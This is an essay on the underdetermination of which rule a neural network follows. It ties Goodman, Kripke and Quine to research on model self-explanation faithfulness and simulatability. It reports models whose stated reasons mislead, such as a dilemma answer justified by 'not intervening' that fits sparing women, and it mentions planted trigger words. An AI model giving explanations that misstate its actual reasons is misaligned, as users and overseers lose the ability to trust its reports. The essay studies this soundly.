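# Underdetermination in judging which rule a neural network implements

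## What it means to follow a rule, and why passing tests leaves the rule open

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable parameters, called weights, which a training procedure sets using examples. Nobody writes down the rule that the trained network will apply. Suppose a network sorts short texts into "True" and "False", and so far it has answered "True" for every text containing the word "lizard" and "False" for every text without it. Other rules would have produced the same answers on those texts, so the natural conclusion that the network looks for the word "lizard" may be wrong, even though no test has contradicted it. If the network is a language model, which produces text, it may describe its rule the same way when asked, and that description may also be wrong. Philosophers of science call this situation underdetermination, meaning that the evidence fits two or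 more incompatible hypotheses equally well.

A *rule* is a mapping from inputs to outputs that someone can state, such as "answer True if the text contains the word lizard". An *algorithm* is a rule together with the intermediate steps that lead to the output. The *domain* is all the inputs that a claim about the rule covers, whether or not anyone has tried them. A *probe* is an input used to test the network, and a *candidate rule* is any rule that fits everything observed so far. A *self-explanation* is a model's own statement of the rule or reasons behind its outputs.

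### Three strengths of agreement

"The network follows this rule" can mean at least three things. Let T be the set of tested inputs, D the domain, f the stated rule and g the function the network computes. The weakest claim is that the rule and the network agree on the tests, so f(x) = g(x) for every x in T. A stronger claim is *extensional equivalence*, which means that f(x) = g(x) for every x in D. The term comes from logic, where a function's "extension" is the full set of its input-output pairs. *Intensional equivalence* is stronger still. It requires the network to reach the same outputs by the same steps as the rule, so it compares two algorithms. Intensional equivalence implies extensional equivalence, which implies agreement on the tests, but neither converse holds.

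Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to recover algorithms from trained networks, have started to study directly whether two networks follow the same steps. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) introduces the term "interpretive equivalence" for two networks that share a mechanistic interpretation. It also presents a method for estimating whether two networks are equivalent in this sense without interpreting either one.

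Testing alone establishes agreement only on T, which can be much weaker than agreement on D. If the output is True or False, each untested input leaves two possibilities, so the number of mappings that fit the tests is 2 raised to the number of untested inputs. Texts of five words from a vocabulary of 1,000 make a domain of 10¹⁵ inputs. A million tests leave 999,999,999,000,000 of them untested, so the number of mappings that still fit is 2 to that power. Nearly all of these mappings are too irregular for anyone to state, so they do not count as rules in the sense used here, but many of the others do.

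### Lizard and zyrpluk

Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans (2024) give one such pair of candidate rules in *Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?*, a study of whether models can state the rules they have learned. The first rule is "contains the word lizard". The second is "contains the word lizard or the word zyrpluk", where "zyrpluk" is a made-up word.

| The text contains | "contains lizard" | "contains lizard or zyrpluk" |
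|---|---|---|
| neither word | False | False |
| lizard only | True | True |
| both words | True | True |
| zyrpluk only | False | True |

The two rules differ only in the last row. A single probe of that kind would distinguish them, but a tester who draws probes from ordinary English will never produce one and has no reason to think of it. We can construct a rival to the lizard rule in the same way with any other invented word, so there are endlessly many.

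Whether two rules are equivalent depends on the domain. Over texts made only of common English words, "contains lizard" and "contains lizard or zyrpluk" are extensionally equivalent, and a self-explanation that mentions only "lizard" predicts every output correctly. Over all strings of letters, they are different rules. The claim that a network follows the lizard rule is therefore indefinite unless the domain is also specified.

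Sherburn and colleagues concede that the longer rule looks unlikely given what models pick up in training, though it remains logically possible. That judgement is fair for a rule that would have to arise by accident, but it is less reassuring when someone might have planted a trigger word on purpose.

### Two ways to compute XOR

In the lizard case a better probe would settle the matter. The next example is one where no probe can. XOR, short for "exclusive or", is the rule that outputs 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, a and b, is 1. Here are two algorithms for it:

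- the OR/NAND version: (a OR b) AND (a NAND b), where NAND ("not and") gives 0 only if both inputs are 1;
- the AND-NOT version: (a AND NOT b) OR (NOT a AND b).

| a | b | a OR b | a NAND b | OR/NAND output | a AND NOT b | NOT a AND b | AND-NOT output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 0 | 1 | **1** |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | **1** | 1 | 0 | **1** |
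| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | **0** | 0 | 0 | **0** |

The table lists all four inputs in the domain, and the two output columns are identical. Algebra gives the same result. Since a NAND b equals (NOT a OR NOT b), the OR/NAND version expands into four terms joined by OR: (a AND NOT a), (a AND NOT b), (b AND NOT a) and (b AND NOT b). The first and last terms are always 0, and the other two form the AND-NOT version. The two versions are therefore extensionally equivalent over this domain, and even exhaustive testing cannot distinguish them.

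Their intermediate values do differ. In the OR/NAND version, the middle values are (1, 1) for both the input 0, 1 and the input 1, 0, so they don't show which input was 1. The AND-NOT version preserves that information but doesn't distinguish two 0s from two 1s, since its middle values are (0, 0) in both cases. Changing a middle value can also make the two versions' outputs differ. If we set a = b = 1 and force the first middle value to be 1, the OR/NAND version still outputs 0, because a NAND b is 0, but the AND-NOT version outputs 1.

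XOR can be computed in more ways than these two. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, counted 56 distinct formulas for XOR, at most three levels deep, built from AND, OR and negation.

### Underdetermination in general

Evidence can rule out some hypotheses and still leave several possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* opens with a standard example from arithmetic. If we know only that someone spent $10 on apples at $1 each and oranges at $2 each, we can conclude that they did not buy six oranges, but we can't tell whether they bought one orange and eight apples or two oranges and six apples.

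Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper on what interpretability research can justify, call such a set an equivalence class, meaning the hypotheses that nobody can tell apart using the available interactions. Their example is two iron filings, one of them magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveals no difference, but a magnet immediately shows which is which. The size of the class depends on the tools. The two lizard rules belong to the same class when the tester uses only ordinary English probes, but a tester who can type any string can tell them apart. Telling the XOR algorithms apart might be possible, but only with access to the middle values.

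The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls underdetermination "transient" if it holds only for the evidence people have now, and "permanent" if it would remain given all possible evidence. The lizard pair is a transient case. The XOR pair is permanent for input-output evidence, but interpretability researchers disagree about whether other kinds of evidence could settle which rule the network implements.

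Both pairs are examples of what the encyclopedia calls contrastive underdetermination, in which rival theories fit the same data. Underdetermination also has a holist form, which goes back to the physicist Pierre Duhem. A hypothesis yields predictions only when combined with background assumptions, so a failed prediction shows that the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions is false, but not which. When the orbit of Uranus departed from Newton's mechanics, astronomers kept the mechanics, rejected the assumption that there were only seven planets, and found Neptune. They also postulated a planet, Vulcan, to explain Mercury's orbit, but Vulcan did not exist, and the error turned out to be in the mechanics. Failed probes of a network are ambiguous in the same way. If a network answers "False" to a text containing "LIZARD", its rule may be sensitive to capital letters, or it may follow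 the lizard rule and have misread an unusual string.

### Goodman, Kripke and Quine

In 1955, the philosopher Nelson Goodman put the lizard problem in its general form as the "new riddle of induction". A thing is grue if it is green and someone examines it before a certain date, say the start of 2100, or if it is blue and nobody examines it before then. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the same observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue", which conflict about emeralds first examined after that date. The mention of a date in its definition is not a reason to dismiss "grue", because "green" needs the date in its definition if "grue" and its mirror image "bleen" are the basic words. Goodman concluded that the form of a hypothesis, even combined with a perfect record, does not show whether it deserves to be extended to new cases.

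Goodman answered the riddle by appealing to entrenchment. People have used "green" in successful predictions many times and "grue" hardly ever, and where the two conflict, he favors the better-entrenched word. This is a plausible description of human practice, and it explains why a person watching the network thinks of the lizard rule rather than its rival. Whether training has given the network the same preference is a separate empirical question.

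Saul Kripke's *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982) contains a harder argument. Imagine a person who has never added numbers as large as 57 and who now faces "68 + 57". The answer seems to be 125. A sceptic proposes that by "plus" this person has always meant *quus*, where

x quus y = x + y if both x and y are smaller than 57, and 5 otherwise.

Every sum the person has ever done fits both functions, and if "plus" meant quus, the right answer is 5. Goodman's riddle is about which prediction the evidence supports. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's article *Kripke's Wittgenstein* stresses that Kripke's sceptic asks a different question, whether any fact about the person makes it true that they meant plus. The sceptic grants them perfect memory and flawless arithmetic. Citing a further rule, for instance that adding means counting out two heaps of marbles and then counting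 the union, doesn't help, because "count" may have meant *quount*, a deviant operation that matches counting in all past cases. If the argument works, it shows that neither past use nor any instruction in the head fixes which rule a person follows.

The main reply to Kripke's sceptic is that meaning addition consists in being disposed to give the correct total for any sum, including sums nobody has posed. The sceptic has three objections. First, a person's dispositions are finite, so they also fit a function that differs from addition only for numbers too large for anyone to handle. Second, people are also disposed to make mistakes. If someone regularly answers 10 to "6 + 5", that answer cannot count as an error in addition on this view, because the person's rule is whatever fits the answers they give. Third, meaning is supposed to determine what a person *ought* to say, not just what they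 will say.

The first objection is weaker for a trained network than for Kripke's speaker. The network's weights are fixed once training ends, its inputs have a maximum length, and anyone with a copy can run it on "68 + 57" to see what it outputs. Apart from random sampling of outputs, there is a fact about which mapping it computes over every input it can accept. But the objection from error still applies. If the network answers 10 to "6 + 5", that settles one entry in the mapping, but not whether the network is adding incorrectly or correctly following a different rule.

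It also remains hard to know what the mapping is. In *Rethinking Evaluation for Principled Generalization Using a Kripkean Challenge*, Barman, Naim and Asher (2026) apply the quus argument to language models. They argue, against the dispositional reply, that an evaluator still needs a reason to credit the model with a plus disposition over a quus disposition. The models they tested on addition were almost perfect up to the number of digits used in training, but accuracy collapsed on longer numbers, so a tester who stayed within the training lengths would have seen what looked like addition.

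Kripke's solution, which he drew from Wittgenstein, gives up the search for an inner fact. A community may say that a speaker means plus if the speaker's answers agree with its own in enough cases, and it corrects the speaker when they do not. Barman and colleagues doubt that this solution applies to models, because a speaker remains answerable to an ongoing practice, while a model is tested against a benchmark, which is a fixed list of judgements about particular cases. They add that a practice determines which answers count as correct but not what capacity produces them.

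The XOR pair raises the question of what produces the answers, which was also central to a dispute between the philosopher W. V. Quine and the linguist Noam Chomsky. In *Methodological Reflections on Current Linguistic Theory*, Quine (1970) imagines two schools in Denmark that teach boys English from different grammars. The grammars are extensionally equivalent, meaning that they generate the same infinite set of well-formed sentences, and the boys all end up sounding alike. Both grammars *fit* every boy's behaviour because they describe it correctly, but each *guides* only the boys who learned it. Quine treats guiding as causal and requires that a person know the rule and be able to state it.

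Chomsky held that ordinary speakers have one system of grammatical rules implicitly in mind, even though they can state few of them. On this view, two grammars can be extensionally equivalent, meaning that they generate the same strings, and yet one may be right and the other wrong. Quine did not rule this out, but asked what the evidence would be. Suppose one grammar divides the string ABC into AB and C, and the other divides it into A and BC. Judgements about which strings are well formed cannot show which grammar is right. The evidence would have to be some further observable disposition, perhaps a readiness to accept certain transformations or inferences and refuse others. Quine argued that asking the speakers would not help, because an investigator who has no test for the "real" parts of a sentence does not understand the question either. He called this an "oddly warped circle". Asking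 a language model which of the two XOR algorithms it uses is circular in the same way, unless there is some independent account of what would make its answer true.

Gareth Evans offered such an account in 1981. Wright (1986), discussing Evans, sets out the view that a theory of what speakers tacitly know must fit the causal structure of the physical states, presumably in the brain, that underlie their dispositions. Evans used a toy language of a hundred sentences, each combining one of ten names with one of ten predicates. A speaker might understand it through a hundred separate states, one per sentence, or through twenty, one for each name and predicate. Both speakers would understand every sentence correctly. But in the speaker with twenty states, a single state would lie behind all ten sentences about John, and an investigator could in principle find this causal difference. King, in *Quine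 and Chomsky*, reports a general consensus that Chomsky answered Quine in their original exchange, but argues that the consensus is mistaken.

In 1981, Evans's proposal was almost impossible to test on human speakers. With a neural network, a researcher who has the weights can inspect the physical states directly, recording every internal value and changing any of them during the computation. Three views differ on how much this access helps in judging a self-explanation. On all three, the explanation should be *faithful*, meaning that it describes what actually produces the output.

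On the behavioural view, an explanation is faithful if it correctly predicts what the network does over a wide enough range of inputs, including inputs unlike its training data. On the mechanistic view, it must also match the steps the network takes from input to output, so it would be false to say that a network uses the OR/NAND version if it runs the AND-NOT version. On the indeterminacy view, several incompatible algorithms often describe the same network equally well, even after a complete inspection of its insides, and in those cases there is no single right answer.

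## The view that behaviour over a wide range of inputs decides

People who use a neural network rely on its outputs. A hospital that screens patients with a model needs to know which patients the model will flag, and gains little from knowing the intermediate values it computes. The behavioural view therefore judges a model's explanation of itself by how well it predicts the model's outputs. Sherburn and colleagues include this standard in their definition of a faithful explanation, which requires tests both on new examples that resemble the training data and on out-of-distribution inputs, a kind the training data did not contain.

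Behaviour is also the evidence most people can get. The companies that sell the strongest language models usually keep the weights private, so an outside auditor can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see internal values. Inputs and outputs are enough to test a claim such as "I answer True if the text contains the word lizard". To test a claim about the steps between input and output, the auditor would need the weights and a way of translating internal values into steps, and researchers disagree about what counts as a legitimate translation.

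The best argument for the view is that if the stated rule and the network agree on every input in the domain, a user who trusts the explanation will never expect an output that the network doesn't give. For example, if a network computes XOR using the AND-NOT version but describes the OR/NAND version, the mistake does this user no harm.

In *Self-CTRL*, Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026) adopt the same view of explanation and imagine a model whose stated policy is to refuse a request if and only if it contains the word "bomb". The policy is silly, but if the statement is accurate, an auditor can use it to tell where the model will refuse too much and where it will refuse too little.

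Behavioural tests can check claims about reasons as well as rules. *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) defines the influence of a factor in an input as the probability that the answer changes when a random alternative replaces that factor. In the paper's example, a model must say which of two job candidates is more likely to be hired. Replacing "White man" with "Asian woman" does not change the answer, so the influence of identity is 0. Deleting the requirement of punctuality flips the answer, so the influence of the job requirements is 1. By this measure, a model that cited punctuality as its reason would be right, regardless of its internal computation.

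Changing one factor at a time misses interactions, as Zhang and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose a network follows the rule "contains lizard or zyrpluk" and the text contains both words. Replacing either word alone leaves the answer at True, so each has an influence of 0, although together they determine the output. A tester can catch interactions by also changing several factors at once, but *m* factors have 2^*m* combinations.

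A tester cannot run every check and has to choose among them. Zhang and colleagues analyse a tester who mostly checks the factors that the model reports as important. This choice backfires if the model is scored on the accuracy of its reports. Suppose a factor's true influence is 0.5 and the tester estimates it from three replacements. The estimate has a variance of 0.5 × 0.5 / 3, or about 0.083, so under a squared-error penalty even an accurate report loses 0.083 on average each time the tester checks it. A model that reports no important factors is not checked and loses nothing. The remedy is to choose some of the checks independently of what the model reported.

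### ArticulateRules

Sherburn and colleagues built a dataset called ArticulateRules to apply their definition. They did most of the work by June 2023, so the results are dated, but the design shows what the behavioural view requires in practice. The dataset contains 29 rule functions, which are templates such as "contains the word W" that become rules once the blanks are filled in. Each input is a string of five words or digits. In both tasks, a model is given labelled examples. It then has to label a new string in the classification task, or state the rule in its own words in the freeform articulation task.

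A model's behaviour on ordinary strings is consistent with many candidate rules, so the dataset also has 15 kinds of adversarial input, which alter a string so that the intended rule and similar rules give different results. One replaces "receive" with the misspelling "recieve", another turns "paris" into "parisian", and another swaps "cat" for the Spanish "gato". The researchers aimed for at least 90% accuracy on kinds of alteration that were not used in training. A model that reaches this accuracy behaves enough like the intended rule that the rule can be used to check the model's explanation of its own behaviour.

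The main experiment used GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020. With examples in the prompt but no extra training, it exceeded 90% accuracy on ordinary strings for only 5 of the 29 rule functions. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of examples, raised this to 20. The researchers kept the ten functions on which the model was now perfect and trained it on adversarial strings too, after which it exceeded 90% on both kinds of string for all ten. When they asked it to state the rule, it answered correctly in 0 of 200 cases. After training on correct explanations of other rules, the accuracy of its explanations stayed at zero for seven of the ten functions and rose above 15% for only one.

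The match between GPT-3 and the intended rules was looser than these figures suggest. The researchers repeated the training with one kind of alteration left out, then tested the model on that kind. Accuracy exceeded 90% for all ten rule functions when they left out strings with injected instructions, but for only six when they left out inserted spaces and three when they left out Markdown formatting. So for several rules, the model was following something that differed from the intended rule on new inputs. That alone does not account for the failed explanations, because the researchers also accepted any other rule that described the model's behaviour over the wide range of tests.

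On the three rule functions that each model classified best, GPT-4 without fine-tuning stated the rule correctly about 72% of the time, compared with 7% for GPT-3.

ArticulateRules shows the value of behavioural testing, since it revealed a model that acted in line with a short English sentence but could not produce that sentence. But Sherburn and colleagues call a high score "necessary but insufficient" for faithful self-explanation, because a model might state the right rule only because it is the most likely continuation of the prompt. This caution goes beyond their own definition, which requires only that the description be accurate, however the model arrived at it.

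### Later models

The worry about guessing was realistic. *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning*, a LessWrong post, describes experiments that trained two newer open models, Llama 3.1 8B and gpt-oss-20b, to solve tasks without writing out any reasoning. In one task, the model had to look up two symbols in a table of numbers, combine the numbers and look up the result in a table of colours. When the hidden operation was addition, the trained model often described it correctly, but it had done so at a similar rate before training, so it was probably guessing the most obvious operation. The post therefore relies on a version with subtraction. On chess puzzles and a small invented board game, the models got better at choosing moves, but their accounts of the rules did not improve and often included made-up rules.

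A strict behaviourist can accept a lucky guess about which rule a network follows, since it informs the user as well as a well-founded answer would. But guesses succeed only when the network follows the rule anyone would expect, and an explanation would be most valuable when the rule is unusual.

Zheng, Misra and colleagues (2026), in *HERO'S JOURNEY*, used a text adventure game to measure both how well players use a rule and how well they state it. The player reads accounts of earlier quests, infers a hidden rule (for example, that a guardian's class determines the size of the weapon that defeats it and its role determines the weapon's colour), and must then act on it. The researchers made sure the accounts contained enough information to recover the rule. Humans outperformed the strongest model by 13% on efficient success and by 30% on stating the rule, so the models lagged further behind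 in stating rules than in using them. The models included GPT-5.4-mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash, which are smaller versions of their families, and the largest models may do better.

The evidence about what models can put into words at all is more encouraging. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* (2026) estimates how much of a concept one model can convey to another with the best possible message. Of 1,270 concepts from eight domains, most could already pass between models or were on course to do so as models grew, but a small set tied to identity and social group stayed hard to convey in every model family. One of the paper's two measures checks whether the receiving model can restate the message consistently, and the paper acknowledges that a wrong rule can also pass this check.

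Another way to test self-knowledge is to ask a model how its input would have to change for its answer to flip. The tester then runs the altered input in a fresh session, where the model can't see its earlier answer, and checks whether the answer flips (*LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, 2025). In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026), the pass rate on this kind of test rose by about 12 percentage points with each doubling in model size. Other measures of faithfulness do not rise steadily with size.

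### Counterfactual simulatability

Most language models do not follow a short rule that a researcher planted, so researchers cannot check the models' explanations against a known rule. They can still test whether an explanation helps someone predict the model's behaviour, a property called simulatability. *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* (2026) distinguishes two ways to test it. In forward simulation, the observer sees an input with an explanation and predicts the output. In counterfactual simulation, the observer sees an input, the model's output and its explanation, and predicts the output for a changed input. Counterfactual simulation is the better test of a stated rule, because a rule has to apply to new cases.

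An observer may predict well without using the explanation. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, used language models as observers of text classifiers and chose test cases so that the classifier was wrong on half of them. An observer that always gave the correct category would have scored 50%. Yet observers that saw only the task description and the names of the categories, with no explanation and no examples, scored above 70% on several datasets because they made many of the same mistakes as the classifier. Explanations usually improved scores only a little, and their content sometimes made no difference. One method associated the category "dentist" with words like "Scholarship" and "Professor" and another with "D.D.S." and "teeth", but observers did equally well with both. Explanations helped most when the categories were hard to tell apart,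 such as anger and annoyance.

Hiding the category names creates a different problem. Poché and colleagues tested a dummy explanation that only revealed which real category each anonymous label stood for. It gave no information about how the classifier worked, but it beat every genuine explanation method.

A useful measure therefore has to compare the observer's success with and without the explanation. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, do this with *Normalized Simulatability Gain*, or NSG. A second language model, the predictor, sees a question, the first model's answer, and a slightly different question. It predicts the answer to the different question twice, once without the first model's explanation and once with it. Let *a*₀ be its accuracy without the explanation and *a*₁ its accuracy with it. The plain gain is *a*₁ − *a*₀, but this is hard to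 compare across models, because a predictor that is already right 90% of the time can gain at most 10 points and one that is right half the time can gain 50. Dividing by the largest gain possible, 1 − *a*₀, puts them on the same scale:

NSG = (*a*₁ − *a*₀) / (1 − *a*₀)

For OpenAI's GPT-5.2, predictors were right 72.50% of the time without its explanations and 82.05% with them. The gain is 0.0955 out of a possible 0.2750, so the NSG is 0.0955 / 0.2750 = 34.7%. Since 1 − *a*₀ is the error rate without the explanation, NSG is also the share of the predictor's errors that the explanation removes. Here, errors fall from about 275 to about 180 per thousand predictions.

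An NSG of 1 means that the predictor makes no errors when it has the explanation, 0 means that the explanation doesn't change its accuracy, and a negative value means that the explanation makes it less accurate. The measure becomes unstable when *a*₀ is close to 1. If the predictor is right 98% of the time without the explanation, a change of one percentage point in its accuracy with the explanation changes the NSG by 0.5.

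### Predicting 18 models from their explanations

Mayne and colleagues applied the measure to 18 models from five families, using 7,000 pairs of questions from seven datasets. The questions asked, for example, whether a patient has heart disease, whether an employee will leave, or whom a self-driving car should spare. The two questions in a pair differed in at most two features, and in most of the datasets both were real cases. Five language models served as predictors, and the researchers averaged their accuracies.

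Every model's explanations helped on average, with NSG between 11% and 37%. Depending on the model, about 5 to 15% of explanations were *highly misleading*, meaning they left all five predictors with the wrong answer. The table gives Mayne and colleagues' results for five of the models.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | NSG | Highly misleading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
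| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% | 15.1% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% | 7.4% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% | 7.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% | 6.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 74.6% | 82.4% | 30.8% | 5.8% |

NSG rose steadily with size in the Qwen 3 family but showed no clear trend among the proprietary models. It also varied by subject, averaging 42.8% across models for questions about diabetes but only 6.0% for the self-driving car dilemmas. Some models scored well below zero on the dilemmas, including Gemma 3 12B at −30.4%, which means an observer would have predicted that model better by ignoring what it said.

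One dilemma shows how an explanation can mislead. GPT-5.2 was asked to choose between driving straight on, which would kill four men, and swerving, which would kill four women. It chose to drive on, citing a "principle of not taking active measures". When the researchers swapped the sexes, so that driving on would kill the women, it swerved into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same. The first answer was consistent with both "never intervene" and "spare the women", and the model's explanation gave the more respectable rule. The second answer ruled out "never intervene". A behaviourist can fairly point out that a single well-chosen probe showed the stated principle to be false without any access to the weights, although two answers do not prove that the model was sparing women.

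If a model sometimes answers the same question differently, no explanation can enable an observer to predict it perfectly. Mayne and colleagues ran two of the models repeatedly and estimated that a perfect predictor would reach an NSG of 77.8% for Qwen 3 32B and 91.0% for Gemma 3 27B. The actual figures were around 35% for both, so randomness explains less than half of the shortfall from 100%.

Some of the gain from explanations may come from making the predictors less likely to expect a change, which any plausible explanation might do. Without explanations, the predictors tended to expect too much change. When a model kept its answer, they wrongly predicted a switch in 17 to 39% of cases, compared with 12 to 20% when they saw the explanation.

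Mayne and colleagues checked this by replacing each explanation with one written by a model from another family that had given the same answer. These outside explanations produced an NSG of 28 to 33%, against 30 to 36% for the models' own. The models' own explanations scored higher in all five families, by 1.7 to 4.3 percentage points, which the researchers take as a sign that models have privileged access to their own workings. However, the outside explanations still delivered roughly nine-tenths of the gain. A behaviourist would value the explanations no less for this, since a prediction is equally useful wherever it comes from. But it makes a high NSG mostly evidence that an explanation is sensible, and only slight evidence that the model has reported something about itself.

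The size of the gain also depends on the observers and the questions. The two strongest predictors gained about 5 points from explanations and the other three about 11 or 12, since the stronger ones were already more accurate without help. Hong and Roth (2026), in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?*, found that explanations helped both human observers and language models, but that the benefit varied with how they constructed the changed questions. Their observers also had the opposite bias, tending to predict that the model would repeat its original answer. Explanations made them more likely to predict a change.

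### Training models to be predictable

If a good explanation is one that helps predict a model's behaviour, developers can reward models for giving such explanations. Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, applied this to chains of thought, the reasoning that a model writes out before it answers. In one setting, they inserted cues such as "A Stanford professor thinks the answer is X" and rewarded reasoning that let an observer tell whether the cue had changed the answer. The observer's score rose by 35 points. With more varied changes to the question, accuracy rose by only 2 points, and the training did not carry over to cues that argued against an answer. A model can evidently learn to reveal one kind of influence without becoming much more predictable in general.

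Pres and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to write rules describing which requests it would refuse. On 400 borderline requests, its NSG rose from −0.09 to 0.81. In another test, a separate model read each rule and wrote new requests that the rule implied Llama would refuse. Llama refused 36% of these requests before training and 92% afterwards. The researchers also trained the model's behaviour to fit its rules. This cut the success rate of harmful requests on a standard test from 15% to 0.5%, but the model's NSG was −0.29. The rules had stayed vague, and an observer did better without them.

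Without safeguards, the model drifted towards claiming that its rule was to "be safe" in every situation. This may have been accurate by the model's own standard of safety, but it was too vague for anyone to predict what the model would do. The behavioural view therefore has to require more than agreement between rule and behaviour. The rule must also exclude some behaviour, and the tests must include both inputs where the rule permits that behaviour and inputs where it doesn't. Pres and colleagues ran into this problem with Qwen3-8B, which complied with so many requests that the training data contained almost no refusals for a rule to explain.

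### Right predictions, wrong rule

The main objection to the behavioural view is that a rule can correctly predict what a network does even if the network doesn't implement that rule. *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules* (2025) raises this objection for language models that sort objects correctly after seeing examples. Such a model might have learned the logical rule, or it might be computing a complicated function that approximates the rule but that nobody could put into words.

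Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, found a gap of this sort in people. Their 200 participants predicted whether an AI would label each of a series of jagged curves A or B. The researchers simulated the AI, so they knew its rule exactly. It labelled a curve A if a particular stretch contained an added peak and B if that stretch contained a valley. A coloured overlay, presented as an explanation, highlighted that stretch but did not show which class it indicated. Participants practised on 20 curves with feedback, predicted the labels of another 20 without it, and then described in their own words the pattern they thought the AI was using.

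Of the 51 participants whose overlays were fully accurate, 23 predicted at least 16 of the 20 test curves correctly. Someone guessing at random would reach that score about 0.6% of the time, so luck explains almost none of these results. Only 12 of the 23 described the right rule, while nine described a wrong one and two reported no pattern. Wrong answers in the study included the curve's overall trend and the position of the highlighted area. By contrast, 12 of the 14 participants who stated the right rule also reached that score.

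The study bears on simulatability tests, which treat an observer's successful predictions as a sign that the observer has grasped the rule. Among these participants, that inference would have been right about half the time. The study does not show that people, let alone language models, misreport their own reasoning, because the participants were describing the AI's rule.

The behaviourist can fairly reply that the study scored the participants' predictions, whereas the behavioural standard applies to the sentences they wrote. Someone who wrote about the overall trend may have been responding to peaks but struggled to find the words, a possibility that Baer and colleagues raise. A researcher could test the sentence by giving it to a newcomer, or turning it into a program, and counting how often the resulting predictions match the AI's. A few curves with a falling trend and a peak in the highlighted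 stretch would probably show that the sentence is wrong. On this reply, the nine wrong statements are unfaithful by the behavioural standard too, and the mistake is to treat a person's success at prediction as the success of their explanation.

The study also fell short of the view's own standard, because twenty curves, all generated in the same way, are not a wide range of inputs. The comparison of predictions with stated rules was exploratory and relied on a single open question. The two people who coded the answers initially disagreed on 27 of the 200.

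This reply works whenever the wrong rule and the right one give different outputs somewhere in the domain. A bank's model might reject applicants from one postcode, in a town where everyone in that postcode belongs to the same ethnic group and nobody elsewhere does. Over the town's real applicants, "rejects by postcode" and "rejects by ethnicity" are extensionally equivalent, and a critic will say that it matters enormously which is true. The behaviourist can agree, and propose testing the model on invented applicants who live in the postcode but belong to another group. This widens the domain from actual applicants to possible ones. The same reply answers many supposed counterexamples to the behavioural view.

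Widening the domain shrinks the share of it that anyone can test, so a rival like the zyrpluk rule can easily go unnoticed. NSG is an average, and Mayne and colleagues warn that an average may not give enough assurance where safety depends on the worst case. Pres and colleagues likewise expect their method to miss rare behaviour. The argument that a perfectly predictive explanation leaves no practical error is sound, but it concerns agreement over the whole domain, and every experiment described here measured agreement only on a sample.

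If two rules agree on every input the network can accept, no other input can distinguish them, and the behaviourist will say that no fact settles which one the network implements. A critic who still thinks that only one of the two XOR algorithms truly describes a network has to find the difference in the steps by which the network computes the answer.

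## The view that the steps inside the network decide

On the mechanistic view, a false description of a network's steps is a mistake even if no input could expose it, as with the two versions of XOR. The best answer to a behaviourist who asks why this matters is that two networks can agree on every input and still respond very differently when developers edit them, retrain them for new tasks or round off their weights to save memory.

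### Editing, retraining and damage

Suppose two small networks compute XOR, one using each version. Each network has two middle units, which hold the two middle values, and a final unit that combines them.

| Change | OR/NAND network | AND-NOT network |
|---|---|---|
| One middle unit fails and always gives 0 | always outputs 0, so it is right on two of the four inputs | right on three of the four inputs |
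| Someone retrains only the final unit to compute "a and b" | can succeed | cannot succeed |
| Someone retrains only the final unit to compute "a but not b" | cannot succeed | can succeed |

The final unit cannot learn to separate inputs that have identical middle values. These inputs are (0, 0) and (1, 1) in the AND-NOT network, and (0, 1) and (1, 0) in the OR/NAND network.

Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, studied damage mathematically in two-layer linear networks, which multiply the input by one set of weights and the result by another. The smallest such network outputs *w*₂ × *w*₁ × *x*. This equals *x* if both weights are 1, or if *w*₁ is 10 and *w*₂ is 0.1. If an error adds 0.1 to *w*₂, the first network outputs 1.1*x* and the second outputs 2*x*. In larger networks, Braun and colleagues found that they could arrange the values in the hidden layer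 (the layer between input and output) almost at will, even in the shape of an elephant, without changing the outputs on the training data. This freedom remained when the network had to withstand noisy inputs or do well on new data, but not when it had to withstand errors in its weights. The hidden values then had to reflect the structure of the task. *Synaptic balancing* (2021) gives a similar example with two recurrent networks, which carry a state forward from one moment to the next. The two networks produce identical outputs without noise but different outputs with it.

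*Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025) gives an example of editing, using networks that draw a skull by converting each pixel's coordinates into a colour. Such a network can encode the skull's symmetry once and use it for both halves. Conventional training usually produced a network that drew the halves through two separate but tangled pathways, even when the picture matched perfectly, and changing the weights revealed this difference.

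These results support the mechanistic view less directly than they seem to. Weights of 1 and 1 differ from weights of 10 and 0.1 only in scale, and most people would say that both networks take the same steps. Networks that run the same algorithm can therefore respond differently to damage. The XOR pair supports the view more directly, because the differences in the table come from the algorithms themselves.

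### The Clock and the Pizza

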